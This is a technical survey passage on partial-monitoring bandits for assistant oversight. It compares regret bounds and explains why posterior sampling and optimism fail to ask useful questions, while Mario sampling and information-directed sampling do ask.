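Other people ignore most of what they receive and comment clearly on the rest. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose actions reveal losses only with certain fixed probabilities. Suppose the person comments on each piece of work with probability ε and always answers a question. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions, the paper's bound on regret over n rounds is the smaller of (n/ε)^(1/2) and n^(2/3). The two terms are equal at ε = n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million rounds. The paper also proves that its general bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

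A clear comment that arrives with probability ε multiplies the number of rounds needed by 1/ε, while a reaction of strength ε to every piece multiplies it by 1/ε². Over a million rounds, a clear comment on one piece in a hundred is therefore about as useful as a reaction of strength 0.1 to every piece. The model assumes that the chance of a comment doesn't depend on how good the work was, which is doubtful for people who write only to complain.

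The agent does not need to know these probabilities beforehand. The main method of Esposito and colleagues first tries every action in turn, counts how often each gives feedback, and then commits to the feedback it can rely on. A second method first relies on the free feedback and keeps a running bound on its regret. It switches to extra exploration only when it estimates that doing so would reduce its regret. To make this estimate, it also has to learn after each round which feedback the other actions would have produced.

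### Working alongside the person

When the person also works on the task, their actions give clues to what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the person has a private preference and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see their shared reward. The abstract describes an assistant that observes only the person's actions, but the assistant's general learning method also depends on the reward. The assistant is therefore learning from reactions to its work, with the person's action as an extra hint.

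The assistant doesn't have to spend an action on asking, because the person's own actions hint at what they want. But each of those actions must also help with the task, and the most helpful action may be a poor hint. At first the hints also mean nothing to the assistant, because it and the person have no common code.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the person and assistant with the best fixed pair of rules, one that turns the person's preferences into actions and one that turns those actions into the assistant's responses. Their methods guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's total reward over n rounds, minus a term of order n^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors. If the person and assistant agree beforehand on a code that turns sequences of the person's actions into rules for the assistant, the term falls to order n^(1/2). For a million rounds, this reduces the term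 from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The code helps because the person's side keeps revising its plan, and the person can use the code to announce each new plan. Without a code, the assistant has to relearn its responses by trial and error after each revision, so the method is designed to revise rarely. Whether the n^(1/2) rate is possible without a code is an open question.

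The exponent 3/4 does not contradict the four classes, because it is only an upper bound and the comparison is with a pair of rules rather than a single action. The 63 per cent is harder to improve on, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share with slowly growing regret unless two complexity classes, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. A more practical difficulty is that the guarantee requires the person, as well as the assistant, to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. It allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does.

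### Choosing between two drafts

When an agent delivers two drafts and a person indicates which is better, researchers call the problem a *dueling bandit*. In the version that Kirschner and colleagues analyse, a pair's loss is the average of the two drafts' losses, and the signal is the difference between those losses plus noise. Simply choosing the better draft counts as a noisy signal of this kind.

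The agent's best action is to deliver its best draft twice, but the person then has nothing to choose between, so the agent gets no feedback. It can get feedback by delivering two different drafts, a and b. The loss from this mixed pair is exactly halfway between the loss from delivering a twice and the loss from delivering b twice, so where those two losses are equal, the mixed pair is just as good. The game is therefore easy, because a local estimation function may use the mixed pair, and the pair's signal is the difference between a and b that the agent needs to learn.

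A comparison adds at most about half the gap Δ to the regret when one of the two drafts is the best. Drafts that are hard to tell apart require many comparisons, about 1/Δ², but each adds little regret because the worse draft is nearly as good. A pure query adds the same regret whether the answer matters a lot or hardly at all. Asking "Which of these styles do you prefer?" is therefore an easy form of oversight when both samples are usable work, but a hard one when the question replaces the work.

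This holds only if reading the second draft takes no extra effort. If reading it adds a fixed loss r, the mixed pair is worse than the better of its two drafts in every case, so it is dominated and, by the proof above, the game is hard. The effect is gradual, as it was with the loss from asking a question. By the same heuristic, regret is about r^(1/3) n^(2/3) once r is above roughly n^(−1/2). Over a million rounds, r = 0.001 makes almost no difference, and r = 0.01 about doubles the regret, from 1,000 to 2,200.

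The agent may also be unable to compare every pair. For example, an editing tool might show each revision only beside the version it came from. To compare the first version with the ninth, the agent then has to add up eight comparisons, some involving drafts it knows are poor. If the quality of each draft is independent of the others, any two could be the top contenders, so every pair are neighbours. One missing comparison is then enough to make the game hard. If no chain of comparisons connects some of the drafts, the game is hopeless.

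Kirschner and colleagues collected bounds for information-directed sampling in these games and several others. In the table, W is the longest chain of comparisons the agent needs to connect two drafts that might be best. The letter d stands for the number of unknown preferences in the first three rows and the number of outcomes in the last three. There are k actions and m different signals, and r is now the number of dimensions of the unknown that the signals can reveal.

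| Game | Observability | Alignment constant at most | Regret at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit | Local | 4 | d n^(1/2) log n |
| Dueling bandit, any pair | Local | 4 | d n^(1/2) log n |
| Dueling bandit, some pairs only | Global | 4W² | (n d W log n)^(2/3) |
| Finite, no degenerate or duplicate actions | Local | 4k²m³ | k m^(3/2) n^(1/2) r log(nr) |
| Finite | Local | 4m d k^(d+2) | (n m d k^(d+2))^(1/2) r log(nr) |
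| Finite | Global | m d k^(d+2) | (m d k^(d+2))^(1/3) (n r log(nr))^(2/3) |

(In the fourth row, their own table prints m² for the alignment constant, but their lemma gives m³, which also fits the regret bound.)

The first two rows show that the bound for learning from comparisons is the same as the bound for seeing a noisy version of each action's loss. In the third row, a chain of eight links multiplies the bound by 8^(2/3) = 4. The errors of the separate comparisons add up along the chain, so the agent must make each comparison more times. In the last two rows, the bounds again grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

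### Marks on the top of a list

An assistant that proposes ten restaurants may hear about only the first two or three. In *top-k feedback*, the agent ranks a fixed set of items and learns which of the first k are relevant to the person (k here counts items, not actions). Chaudhuri and Tewari had introduced the model and shown in 2017 that two common measures of loss make the game hard at k = 1. The answer for larger k came from Zhang and Tewari (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, and it depends on what the person loses from a bad ranking:

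| Loss, for ten items | Feedback on the top 1 to 8 | Feedback on the top 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss: pairs with an irrelevant item above a relevant one | Hard | Easy |
| Discounted cumulative gain: less credit for relevant items in lower places | Hard | Easy |
| Precision: relevant items in the first few places, in any order | Easy | Easy |

For any number of items, the game is hard under the first two measures unless the feedback covers all of the items or all but one. Both measures depend on every place in the ranking, so two rankings are neighbours if they differ only by a swap of two items in consecutive places. No third ranking is as good in every case where the two tie. If both items are below the top k places, which are the ones that get feedback, the agent learns nothing about them from either ranking. It can learn about them only by moving one towards the top, which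 pushes down items that it knows to be better. With feedback on nine of ten items, the lowest possible swap is between the ninth and tenth places. Each of the two rankings reveals the item it puts ninth, so the agent can learn about both items by using both rankings.

Precision is easier because the order within the first few places doesn't affect it. Suppose the agent has to pick three restaurants and is unsure about the third. It can put that one first, where the person will mark it, without making the list any worse. So a mark on the top item alone is enough to make this an easy game.

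These free rearrangements also make the problem manageable for a computer. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings, but with feedback on the top item only, Zhang and Tewari only need to track which three items are chosen and which of them comes first. That leaves 360 actions, and their method still achieves regret of order n^(1/2).

Chaudhuri and Tewari had also shown that the normalised versions of such measures, including normalised discounted cumulative gain, are worse than hard, with regret proportional to n when the person marks only the top item. Normalising divides a ranking's score by a number that depends on the relevance of all the items together. From one mark per round, the agent can learn how often each item is relevant, but not which items are relevant at the same time.

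### What a designer can change

People who build such agents cannot choose the user's preferences, but they can often choose the price of a question, whether the work draws reactions, and which comparisons the agent may offer. The heuristics above give a rough idea of the effects over a million rounds, ignoring constants:

| Arrangement | Approximate regret |
|---|---|
| Silent work, pure queries at a price of 1 | 10,000 |
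| Silent work, pure queries at a price of 1/8 | 5,000 |
| Clear comments on one piece of work in ten | 3,200 |
| A reaction of strength 0.5 to every piece | 2,000 |
| Two usable drafts, any pair allowed | 1,000 |
| Two drafts, with a longest chain of eight comparisons | 40,000 |

The burden of each question matters least of the three, because regret falls only with its cube root. Shortening a question so that it takes half as long to answer reduces regret by about a fifth. Timing may help more if questions are much less of a burden at some moments than at others. Kirschner and colleagues consider an agent that sees a context before each decision and knows how often each context occurs. If the same preferences matter in many contexts, the agent can wait for one in which it can learn about them with little burden on the person, such as when the person is already reviewing a draft. In their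 bound, regret rises with at most the cube root of how rare these moments are, so if they occur in one round in a thousand, the bound is at most ten times as large.

A person's reactions to the agent's work can turn a hard form of oversight into an easy one, as well as change the constant factor. A "wrong folder" button next to each message takes no effort to ignore, and even occasional clicks give the email agent evidence from its ordinary work. The button only helps if the person sees the filed messages, and they seldom see those in a spam folder that stays out of sight.

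With comparisons, a few extra links can reduce regret substantially. Suppose nine drafts form a chain of eight links. If the tool also allows the first and last drafts to be compared, the longest chain falls to four links, and the regret in the table falls from about 40,000 to 25,000. If it instead allows every draft to be compared with one standard draft, the longest chain has two links however many drafts there are, and the regret is about 16,000. The game is still hard in both cases, because two drafts that might both be the best can lack a direct comparison.

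## Why posterior sampling does not ask

The four classes describe what the best possible method can achieve. An agent that uses a standard method can do far worse, even in an easy game. One of the most successful methods for bandits is *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. In the spam game, an agent that uses it can file messages forever without asking a question.

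### The rule and why it works in bandits

In each round, the agent chooses each action with a probability equal to its current probability that the action is best. It can do this without calculating those probabilities, by sampling one hypothesis from its posterior and taking the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

Suppose an agent suggests an article each morning from one of two news sources and learns whether the person reads it. If the agent gives source A a 70 per cent chance of being the better one, it picks A on 70 per cent of mornings and B on the rest. Each time it picks B, it gets evidence about B. If B is worse, the agent gradually becomes sure of this and stops picking it.

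The proof that this works rests on a simple fact, which *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) describes as the key step. Given everything the agent has seen so far, the action it takes, Aₜ, and the best action, A\*, have the same probability distribution. So if the agent can compute some number U(a) for each action from what it has seen, the average of U(Aₜ) equals the average of U(A\*). Let U(a) be the lowest average loss that the evidence still allows for action a. The expected regret in round t is then

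E[ L(Aₜ) − L(A\*) ] = E[ L(Aₜ) − U(Aₜ) ] + E[ U(A\*) − L(A\*) ],

where L(a) is now the true average loss of action a. The second term is at most zero as long as the true losses stay above their lower limits. The first term is at most the width of the agent's uncertainty about the action it takes. In a bandit, taking an action narrows the uncertainty about that same action, to about 1/√j after j tries. Adding up these widths over n rounds and k actions gives a total regret of order (kn)^(1/2). *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) used this connection with confidence limits to turn regret bounds for older methods into bounds for posterior sampling.

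Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling in a bandit with k actions and n rounds is at most (2kn)^(1/2), whatever the prior. With ten actions and a million rounds, that is about 4,500. They also proved a bound of (2n log k)^(1/2), or about 2,100, for cops and robbers, where the agent sees the loss of every action except the one it took. So posterior sampling can work even if the agent never sees its own losses, but the actions that might be best must together reveal enough to show which one is best.

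### The counterexample

Lattimore and Szepesvári's counterexample is the spam game with a prior that gives probability 1/2 to every message being spam and 1/2 to no message being spam. The agent loses c for each question, where c can be any positive number.

The best action is to file every message as spam if they are all spam, and as ordinary mail if none are. Filing correctly loses nothing, while asking loses c, so asking has zero probability of being the best action and posterior sampling never chooses it. Instead, it files each message as spam or as ordinary mail with probability 1/2, then sees a blank, which leaves its beliefs unchanged for the next round. On average, half of its filings are wrong, so its expected regret is n/2. An agent that asked once and then filed everything correctly would have a regret of c.

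With 1,000 messages and c = 0.1, the two figures are 500 and 0.1. The game is easy at this value of c, so the failure does not come from limits on what the agent could find out. The same argument applies to every c above 1/2, where the game is hard.

Posterior sampling can do worse than an agent that doesn't try to learn. In the earlier newsletter example, where spam has a probability of 0.8, an agent that files every issue as spam has an expected regret of 0.2 per issue. Posterior sampling files only 80 per cent of issues as spam, which raises expected regret to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. In a bandit, the agent learns by occasionally taking the action that is less likely to be best, but here doing so adds mistakes and provides no information.

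Asking becomes more valuable as the number of remaining issues grows, but the probability that it is the best action stays at zero, so posterior sampling never asks, however long the horizon. The same is true of every pure query, because a dominated action has no chance of being best under any prior. If the work itself gives no feedback, the agent's beliefs never change, and its Bayesian regret is exactly proportional to n unless it already knows the best action.

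Not asking does less damage when ordinary actions also provide information. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), exactly one of k ordinary actions has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0. An additional action reveals which one it is, but its own reward is never more than 1/2. Posterior sampling never chooses this action and instead tries the ordinary ones, ruling out one with each failure. With 1,000 ordinary actions, it fails about 500 times on average, and each failure adds 1 to its regret. Using the revealing action once would add less than 1 in total. The regret of posterior sampling stops growing once it finds the right action, whereas in the spam game it never stops growing.

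### Learning about the world but not the person

Jeon and Van Roy found the same failure in a setting closer to an AI agent with a user. In their *bandit alignment problem*, the agent has a finite set of working actions and a finite set of questions. Work outcomes depend on unknown facts about the environment, φ, and replies depend on the user's unknown preferences, θ. The agent sees the outcomes and replies, but never sees the reward from its work, which depends on both the outcome and θ.

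They analyse a simple version with N working actions, or arms, and one question about each arm. Suppose an assistant orders lunch every day from one of N kitchens. Kitchen a sends a spicy dish with probability φₐ and a mild one otherwise. The number θₐ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person likes spicy food from that kitchen. A spicy dish has a reward of θₐ and a mild dish has a reward of 1 − θₐ. In terms of losses, the average loss from kitchen a is

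φₐ(1 − θₐ) + (1 − φₐ)θₐ.

For example, if φₐ = 0.9 and θₐ = 0.8, the average loss is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. A question about kitchen a gets the reply "spicy" with probability θₐ and "mild" otherwise, so the agent needs several replies to estimate θₐ well. Each question still has a loss of 2. At the start, the agent considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for each φₐ and θₐ, independently of the others.

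Jeon and Van Roy's Lemma 4 states that a posterior sampling agent here asks with probability zero and chooses each arm with probability 1/N in every round. The lemma is correct that the agent never asks, because every question is a dominated action. But the agent chooses each arm with probability 1/N only at the start, when all the arms look the same. As it orders lunches, it learns how often each kitchen sends spicy food, and the arms stop looking the same.

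Suppose the agent has learned that three kitchens send spicy food with probabilities 0.5, 1 and 1. The first has an average loss of 1/2 whatever the person likes. Each of the others has a loss of 1 − θₐ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The first kitchen is best only if both of the others lose more than 1/2, which has probability 1/4. The other two are each best with probability 3/8. Posterior sampling therefore chooses the first kitchen a quarter of the time, not a third. In general, it comes to favour kitchens whose food is predictable, because these might suit the person very well, although they might equally suit them very badly.

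The error does not affect their Theorem 5, which states that the regret of posterior sampling grows in proportion to n. The agent learns nothing about θ from its orders, so every value of θₐ stays equally likely, and its average stays at 1/2. Putting θₐ = 1/2 into the formula gives an expected loss of 1/2 for every kitchen, whatever φₐ is, so an agent that never asks has this expected loss in every round, however it chooses. If there are at least two kitchens, the one that is actually best has an expected loss below 1/2, and the difference is the regret per round.

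A direct calculation from the prior gives a difference of 5/54, or about 0.09 per round, for two kitchens. For 16 kitchens, the number Jeon and Van Roy used in their experiments, it is about 0.30 per round, or 300,000 over a million rounds. The regret is higher with more kitchens because one of them is more likely to suit the person very well, and the agent has no way to find it. After a million rounds, the agent knows almost exactly what each kitchen sends, but no more about the person's tastes than it did on the first day. Jeon and Van Roy instead recommend information-directed sampling, under which the agent does ask.

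### Optimism

A second popular family of bandit methods uses *optimism*. The agent works out the best case that its evidence still allows for each action, and takes the action whose best case is best. These best cases are called upper confidence bounds when the problem is stated in rewards. In a bandit, an agent that is too optimistic about an action soon corrects its estimate, because it takes that action and sees a disappointing result.

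Jeon and Van Roy point out that optimism has the same fault as posterior sampling, because it too chooses only actions that might be best. Asking about a kitchen loses 2 even in the best case, while every kitchen loses less than 1 in its best case, so an optimistic agent never asks.

In the spam game, optimism can fail even when asking is the best action. Suppose c = 0.01 and half of the messages are spam. At first the agent can't rule out that all of them are spam, so filing a message as spam has a best-case loss of 0, lower than the certain loss of 0.01 from asking. The agent files the message as spam, sees a blank, and learns nothing, so it does the same with the next message. It never asks, and its regret is 0.49 per message.

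*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes the problem for agents that move around an environment, such as a grid of cells. If the agent sees every reward, its high estimate of a cell's reward falls after it visits, and it moves on to another cell. If a cell's reward is hidden, nothing lowers the estimate, and the agent may keep going back.

Confidence limits can still be useful, as long as the agent uses them to decide what it needs to find out. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2012 method of this kind, CBPside, which achieves regret of order n^(1/2) in easy games.

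### When posterior sampling does ask

An agent that uses posterior sampling sometimes asks if, given its beliefs, asking in every round could be the best policy. Suppose each message in the spam game is independently spam with an unknown probability p, and the agent starts by considering every value of p equally likely. When c is below 1/2, asking is best for a share 1 − 2c of these values, so the agent asks in the first round with that probability, which is 0.6 at c = 0.2.

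Suppose every message turns out to be spam. After q replies, all of them "spam", the probability that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.8^(q+1) − 0.2^(q+1). The agent asks with this probability in each round:

| Replies so far | Chance of asking in a round | Average wait for the next question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2 messages |
| 5 | 26% | 4 messages |
| 10 | 9% | 12 messages |
| 20 | 0.9% | 108 messages |
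| 40 | 0.01% | 9,400 messages |

The agent asks about 55 questions in a million messages, and these add only about 11 to its regret. In the counterexample, the agent may face the same messages, with the same regret per question, and never ask. The only difference is the prior. An agent that knows the person wants either everything or nothing could find out which with one question, but under posterior sampling it asks only if it doesn't know this.

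The behaviour changes abruptly at c = 1/2. Above this value, asking is never the best action, so posterior sampling never asks. It files each message one way or the other with equal probability, and its expected regret under the uniform prior is n/4, or 250,000 over a million messages. The best achievable worst-case regret at c = 0.6 is only about 4,600 by the earlier heuristic.

Posterior sampling can ask too little even when there is a chance at first that asking is best. In the earlier hard game with three folders and c = 0.6, asking is best when no folder is right for more than 40 per cent of messages. If every mix is equally likely at first, posterior sampling starts by asking with a probability of 4 per cent. Suppose the three folders are right for 55, 45 and 0 per cent of messages. The agent soon learns from the replies that the third folder is almost never right, so one of the other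 two must be right more than 40 per cent of the time. It then almost stops asking, although it still doesn't know which of the two is better.

By a rough calculation, posterior sampling asks fewer than 50 questions in a million messages, which is too few to tell 55 per cent from 45 per cent reliably. It uses the worse of the two folders about a third of the time, and its regret is around 30,000. A thousand questions would almost certainly identify the better folder and would add only about 150 to the regret.

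### Positive results

The first regret bound for posterior sampling in partial monitoring came from Tsuchiya, Honda and Sugiyama (2020), in *Analysis and Design of Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Partial Monitoring*. They proved that regret grows only like log n, so that going from a thousand rounds to a million merely doubles the bound. The result holds under these conditions:

- The game has finitely many actions and outcomes, and the outcomes come from one fixed distribution.
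- The signals are a linear function of the unknown distribution plus Gaussian noise, instead of separate symbols such as "spam" and "not spam". The prior is also Gaussian.
- The game is *strongly locally observable*, meaning that the agent can estimate the loss difference between any two actions from the signals of those two actions alone.
- One action is strictly better than all the others.
- The agent starts by playing every action at least once, and n is large enough.

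For k actions, d outcomes and m different signals, the bound is of order m k² d Δ log n / Λ², where Δ is the largest gap in average loss between the best action and any other. Λ is the smallest ratio between such a gap and the size of the weights needed to estimate it from signals. The bound is therefore large if some action is almost as good as the best one, or if the signals carry little information about the difference.

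The third condition excludes the spam game, because both ways of filing give only blanks, which don't show which is better. The proof only requires that the agent can compare the best action with each of the others, using only the feedback from those two actions. The spam game meets this weaker condition only when asking is the best action, so the theorem covers the agent that ought to ask about every message, but not the one that needs to ask a few questions and then stop.

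Tsuchiya and colleagues also ran experiments on dynamic pricing, with three, five or seven prices and 10,000 rounds. Their method had the lowest regret of those they tested in both an easy and a hard version of the game. Every price the seller charges reveals whether that customer was willing to pay it, so the work itself gives feedback. They expect posterior sampling to do well in some hard games of this kind, but they believe its worst-case regret in hard games is linear, although nobody had analysed the question.

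The agent's work may also be uninformative only some of the time. Gimelfarb and Kim (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*, study tasks in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. In one example, the agent decides whether to open or close a queue, and it cannot see customers who arrive while the queue is closed. In another, a shop that runs out of stock cannot see how much more it would have sold.

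The analysis assumes a finite list of possibilities and a situation in which the best action is informative whichever possibility is true. The agent must also return to this situation often enough. For example, when a queue is empty, opening it is always right (given a high enough toll) and shows the agent how many customers arrive. Under these conditions, the probability that posterior sampling gives to the false possibilities shrinks exponentially. Its average regret over n rounds is of order 1/n, so its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts.

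An agent that uses posterior sampling learns when doing its job well regularly requires informative actions. A pure query is never the best action, so the agent never makes one. An assistant that has to show the person a finished draft every Friday may therefore learn enough, but one that can learn only by asking optional questions will not.

Choosing between a cheap and an expensive language model is a similar case. In an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, the agent could use the cheap model's answer without learning whether it was right, or pay for the expensive model's answer, which they treated as correct. Paying reveals whether the cheap model was wrong, but it also completes the task, so it is often the best action. Over 12,648 questions, posterior sampling was competitive with the other methods, although the best version of their own method had a lower total cost. They left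 posterior sampling out of a second experiment, on the spam game, because the version they used was designed only for games like the first one.

### Mario sampling

Lattimore and Szepesvári fixed posterior sampling for easy games with a method they call *Mario sampling*. It starts from the same probabilities as posterior sampling and shifts some probability to the actions that the agent needs for its comparisons.

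The agent first finds the greedy action, which has the smallest expected loss in the current round. It then links every other action to its neighbour with the smallest expected loss. Following these links from any action eventually leads to the greedy action, so the links form a tree rooted there.

Next, the agent assigns each action the probability that it is best. If an action has a lower probability than one farther from the root whose path runs through it, the agent moves probability towards the root until the two are equal. It repeats this until every action has at least as much probability as any action behind it, then uses the final values as its action probabilities.

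In the counterexample with c below 1/2, each way of filing has an expected loss of 1/2, and asking has an expected loss of c. Asking is the greedy action, and both ways of filing are linked to it. The water levels start at 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and water flows until each level is 1/3, so the agent asks with probability 1/3 in each round. On average, it files two messages before its first question, each with an expected loss of 1/2. It then learns from the reply how to file everything else, so its total expected regret is about 1 + c, compared with n/2 for posterior sampling.

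The agent may ask even when asking isn't the greedy action. In the newsletter example with c = 0.3, the greedy action is to file as spam, which has the smallest expected loss, 0.2. The two ways of filing are not neighbours, so the link from "file as not spam" to "file as spam" passes through asking. The probability of filing as spam stays at 0.8, the probability of filing as not spam falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 goes to asking.

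The method works because, in an easy game, the agent can compare any action with the greedy one using only the signals from the actions on the path between them. If an action still has a good chance of being best, the transfer of probability ensures that the agent plays the actions on its path often enough to check. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that the transfer never increases the expected loss in the current round and that every action keeps at least 1/k of its original probability.

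Together these facts bound the Bayesian regret for any prior, and the worst-case bound for easy games given earlier follows from this. That bound contains a factor of k^(3/2), which can be reduced to m·k^(1/2) if no path contains more than m actions. Consider a mail-sorting game with 100 folders, where asking loses less than 1/2. Every path between two folders goes through asking, so m is 3 and the bound is about 34 times smaller.

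Mario sampling needs a prior, so it does not by itself provide the worst-case guarantee, which holds without one. Lattimore and Szepesvári later introduced a method called exploration by optimisation. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that it matches the same bounds and can actually be run.

Balagopalan and colleagues found a simpler rule for easy games. The agent estimates how much worse each action is than the one that currently looks best, rather than how likely each action is to be best. The larger an action's gap, the less likely the agent is to take it. If the agent estimates that 95 per cent of messages are spam and c is 0.2, asking looks worse than filing as spam by 0.15, and filing as ordinary mail by 0.9. Late in a long game, the agent asks about six times as often as it files a message as ordinary mail. The agent can also use the text of each message, and its regret is still of order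 n^(1/2).

Neither repair is enough in a hard game. When c is above 1/2, asking is not a neighbour of either way of filing, so it lies on no path between them and receives no probability from them. The simplest remedy is to make the agent ask now and then regardless of its beliefs.

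## Information-directed sampling: weighing regret against what an answer teaches

Under *information-directed sampling* (IDS), the chance that an agent asks a question depends on how much regret its remaining uncertainty causes. An agent that instead asks in every hundredth round asks too little while it knows nothing and keeps asking after it has nothing left to learn. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) introduced IDS for problems in which one action can reveal something about others. A pure query is the extreme case, because everything it reveals is about other actions.

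### The information ratio

In each round, the agent works out two numbers for every action a. G(a) is the expected regret of that round under the agent's current beliefs, meaning how much more a loses on average than the action that is really best. I(a) is the *information gain*, the amount by which the agent expects the signal from a to reduce its uncertainty about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy measure this uncertainty by its entropy,

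H = −[ P₁ log₂ P₁ + … + P_k log₂ P_k ],

where Pᵢ is the probability that action i is the best of the k actions.

With two equally likely candidates, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.72 bits if the agent gives one of them a probability of 80 per cent, and to 0 if the agent is certain. When the candidates start out equally likely, a truthful reply has an information gain of 1 bit. The gain is 0.53 bits if the reply is right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.03 bits if it is right 60 per cent of the time. Filing a message in the spam game has a gain of 0, because the blank never varies.

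The agent can choose at random, so it compares mixes of actions. For a mix π, G(π) and I(π) are the averages of G and I over the actions in the mix. IDS is the rule of choosing the mix with the smallest *information ratio*,

Ψ(π) = G(π)² / I(π).

In the spam counterexample, posterior sampling has an expected regret of 1/2 per round and an information gain of 0, so its ratio is infinite.

Squaring the regret in the formula lets the agent work before it is certain. Suppose the agent minimised G(π)/I(π) instead, and its work gave no feedback. Asking twice as often would double the information but less than double the regret, since the agent also has some regret when it works. So the ratio would be smallest if the agent asked in every round until it was certain. The square penalises high-regret rounds more heavily, so the agent asks less often as its guesses improve.

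The agent never needs to mix more than two actions. If we plot each action as a point, with expected regret on the horizontal axis and information gain on the vertical axis, the possible mixes fill the polygon that these points span. For any given regret, the best mix gains the most information, so it lies on the polygon's upper boundary. Each edge of that boundary joins two corners, and each corner is an action, so the agent can reach any point on the boundary by mixing at most two actions.

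### How often the agent asks

Suppose a person wants one of two things, each with probability 1/2. A wrong guess loses 1, a right guess loses nothing, and guessing gives no feedback. A question gets a truthful answer and loses c. The expected regret of guessing is g = 1/2, and the regret of asking is c. If the agent asks with probability p and otherwise guesses, the information ratio is

Ψ = [ g + p(c − g) ]² / (p I),

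where I is the information gain from the question. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p(c − g) = g. When c is greater than g, the agent therefore asks with probability min(1, g/(c − g)). When c is g or less, it always asks.

The same formula applies if the two possibilities are not equally likely. An agent that is 95 per cent sure what the person wants has g = 0.05.

| Expected regret of the best guess (g) | Chance of asking, c = 0.6 | Chance of asking, c = 2 |
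|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 0.5% |

In the spam counterexample, g is 1/2, so the agent asks in the first round whenever c is at most 1. Its total regret is then c. At c = 2, it files two messages on average before its first question.

The formula for p does not include the information gain I, so when work gives no feedback and there is only one question, the agent asks an overseer who answers vaguely as often as one who answers clearly, provided the answers tell it something. The information gain matters when the agent has several questions to choose from. At the best value of p, the ratio is 4g(c − g)/I, so among questions with c of at least 2g, the agent picks the one with the smallest (c − g)/I.

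Suppose again that g = 1/2. A detailed question loses 2 and always gets the right answer, while a short question loses 1.2 and gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The ratio is 3 for the detailed question and 2.6 for the short one, so the agent chooses the short one and asks it in 71 per cent of rounds. If the short question gets the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, its ratio rises to 5 and the agent chooses the detailed question.

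IDS also favours tests that divide the possibilities evenly. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, only one of d features has any value, and an action can test any group of features at once. Only single-feature actions can be optimal, so posterior sampling tests one feature at a time and may need d tries. Under IDS, the agent tests half of the remaining features each time and needs log₂ d tries, or 10 tries for 1,024 features.

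Choosing at random is essential to the method. Suppose a deterministic rule decides whether to ask based only on the agent's current beliefs. If the agent does not ask, and its work gives no feedback, its beliefs stay the same and it never asks again. If the person's replies are sometimes wrong, the agent may have stopped at a mistaken belief. It can avoid this only by asking under every belief short of certainty, which means asking forever. Russo and Van Roy use an example of this kind to show that any such rule has regret proportional to n under some prior.

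### No allowance for the rounds that remain

The formula for p contains g and c but not n, so an equally unsure agent is as likely to ask in the last round as in the first, even though an answer in the last round is useless. With g = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the agent asks in the last round and loses 0.6, whereas a guess would lose 0.5 on average. With c = 2, it asks one time in three, which raises its expected regret in that round from 0.5 to 1.

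When many rounds remain, the agent waits too long to ask. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure what the person wants, c is 2 and a million rounds remain. If it never asks, its expected regret is 50,000, so it should ask at once. Instead, it has only a 2.6 per cent chance of asking in each round. On average it makes 38 guesses before asking, and these add 1.9 to its regret.

Neither mistake is serious in this example. When the agent asks with probability g/(c − g), its expected regret is 2g in each round until it gets its answer. Over n rounds, that adds up to at most 2gn. The answer comes after (c − g)/g rounds on average, so the total is also at most 2(c − g). An agent that knew n would either ask at once, with a regret of c, or never ask, with an expected regret of gn. IDS therefore has at most twice the regret of the better plan, whatever n is.

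This argument works only if one truthful answer settles the matter. In 2020, Kirschner and colleagues proved the weaker but general result that the estimated regret of the IDS mix in any round is at most twice that of the action that looks best. This bound also limits how much an agent can waste near the end of its task.

Russo and Van Roy deliberately left out the horizon. Finding the best plan for a given horizon n is usually infeasible, because it means working backwards from the last round through every belief the agent might hold. The best plan also hardly changes from one round to the next when the end is far away.

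A rival method, the *knowledge gradient*, does use the horizon. The agent works out how much one more signal would improve its next decision on average, and multiplies this by the number of rounds left. The agent never asks in the last round, and in the example with a million rounds it asks immediately. But the method fails when the agent would need several answers to change its mind. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure, and the person's replies are right 60 per cent of the time. After one contrary reply, the agent is still 73 per cent sure, so its decision stays the same and the knowledge gradient is zero. The agent therefore never asks, although four contrary replies in a row would change its mind, and it has an expected regret of 0.2 in every round. Under IDS with c = 2, the agent asks in 11 per cent of rounds, because a reply reduces the entropy on average even when it leaves the decision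 unchanged.

### From the ratio to a bound on regret

By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in round t is Gₜ = √(Ψₜ Iₜ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of such products:

G₁ + … + Gₙ ≤ √(Ψ₁ + … + Ψₙ) × √(I₁ + … + Iₙ).

Each Iₜ is an expected fall in entropy, and entropy cannot go below zero, so the information gains add up to at most the initial entropy H. If the ratio never exceeds λ, the total regret over n rounds is at most √(λHn). This bound holds for any method, and under IDS the agent makes the ratio as small as it can in each round.

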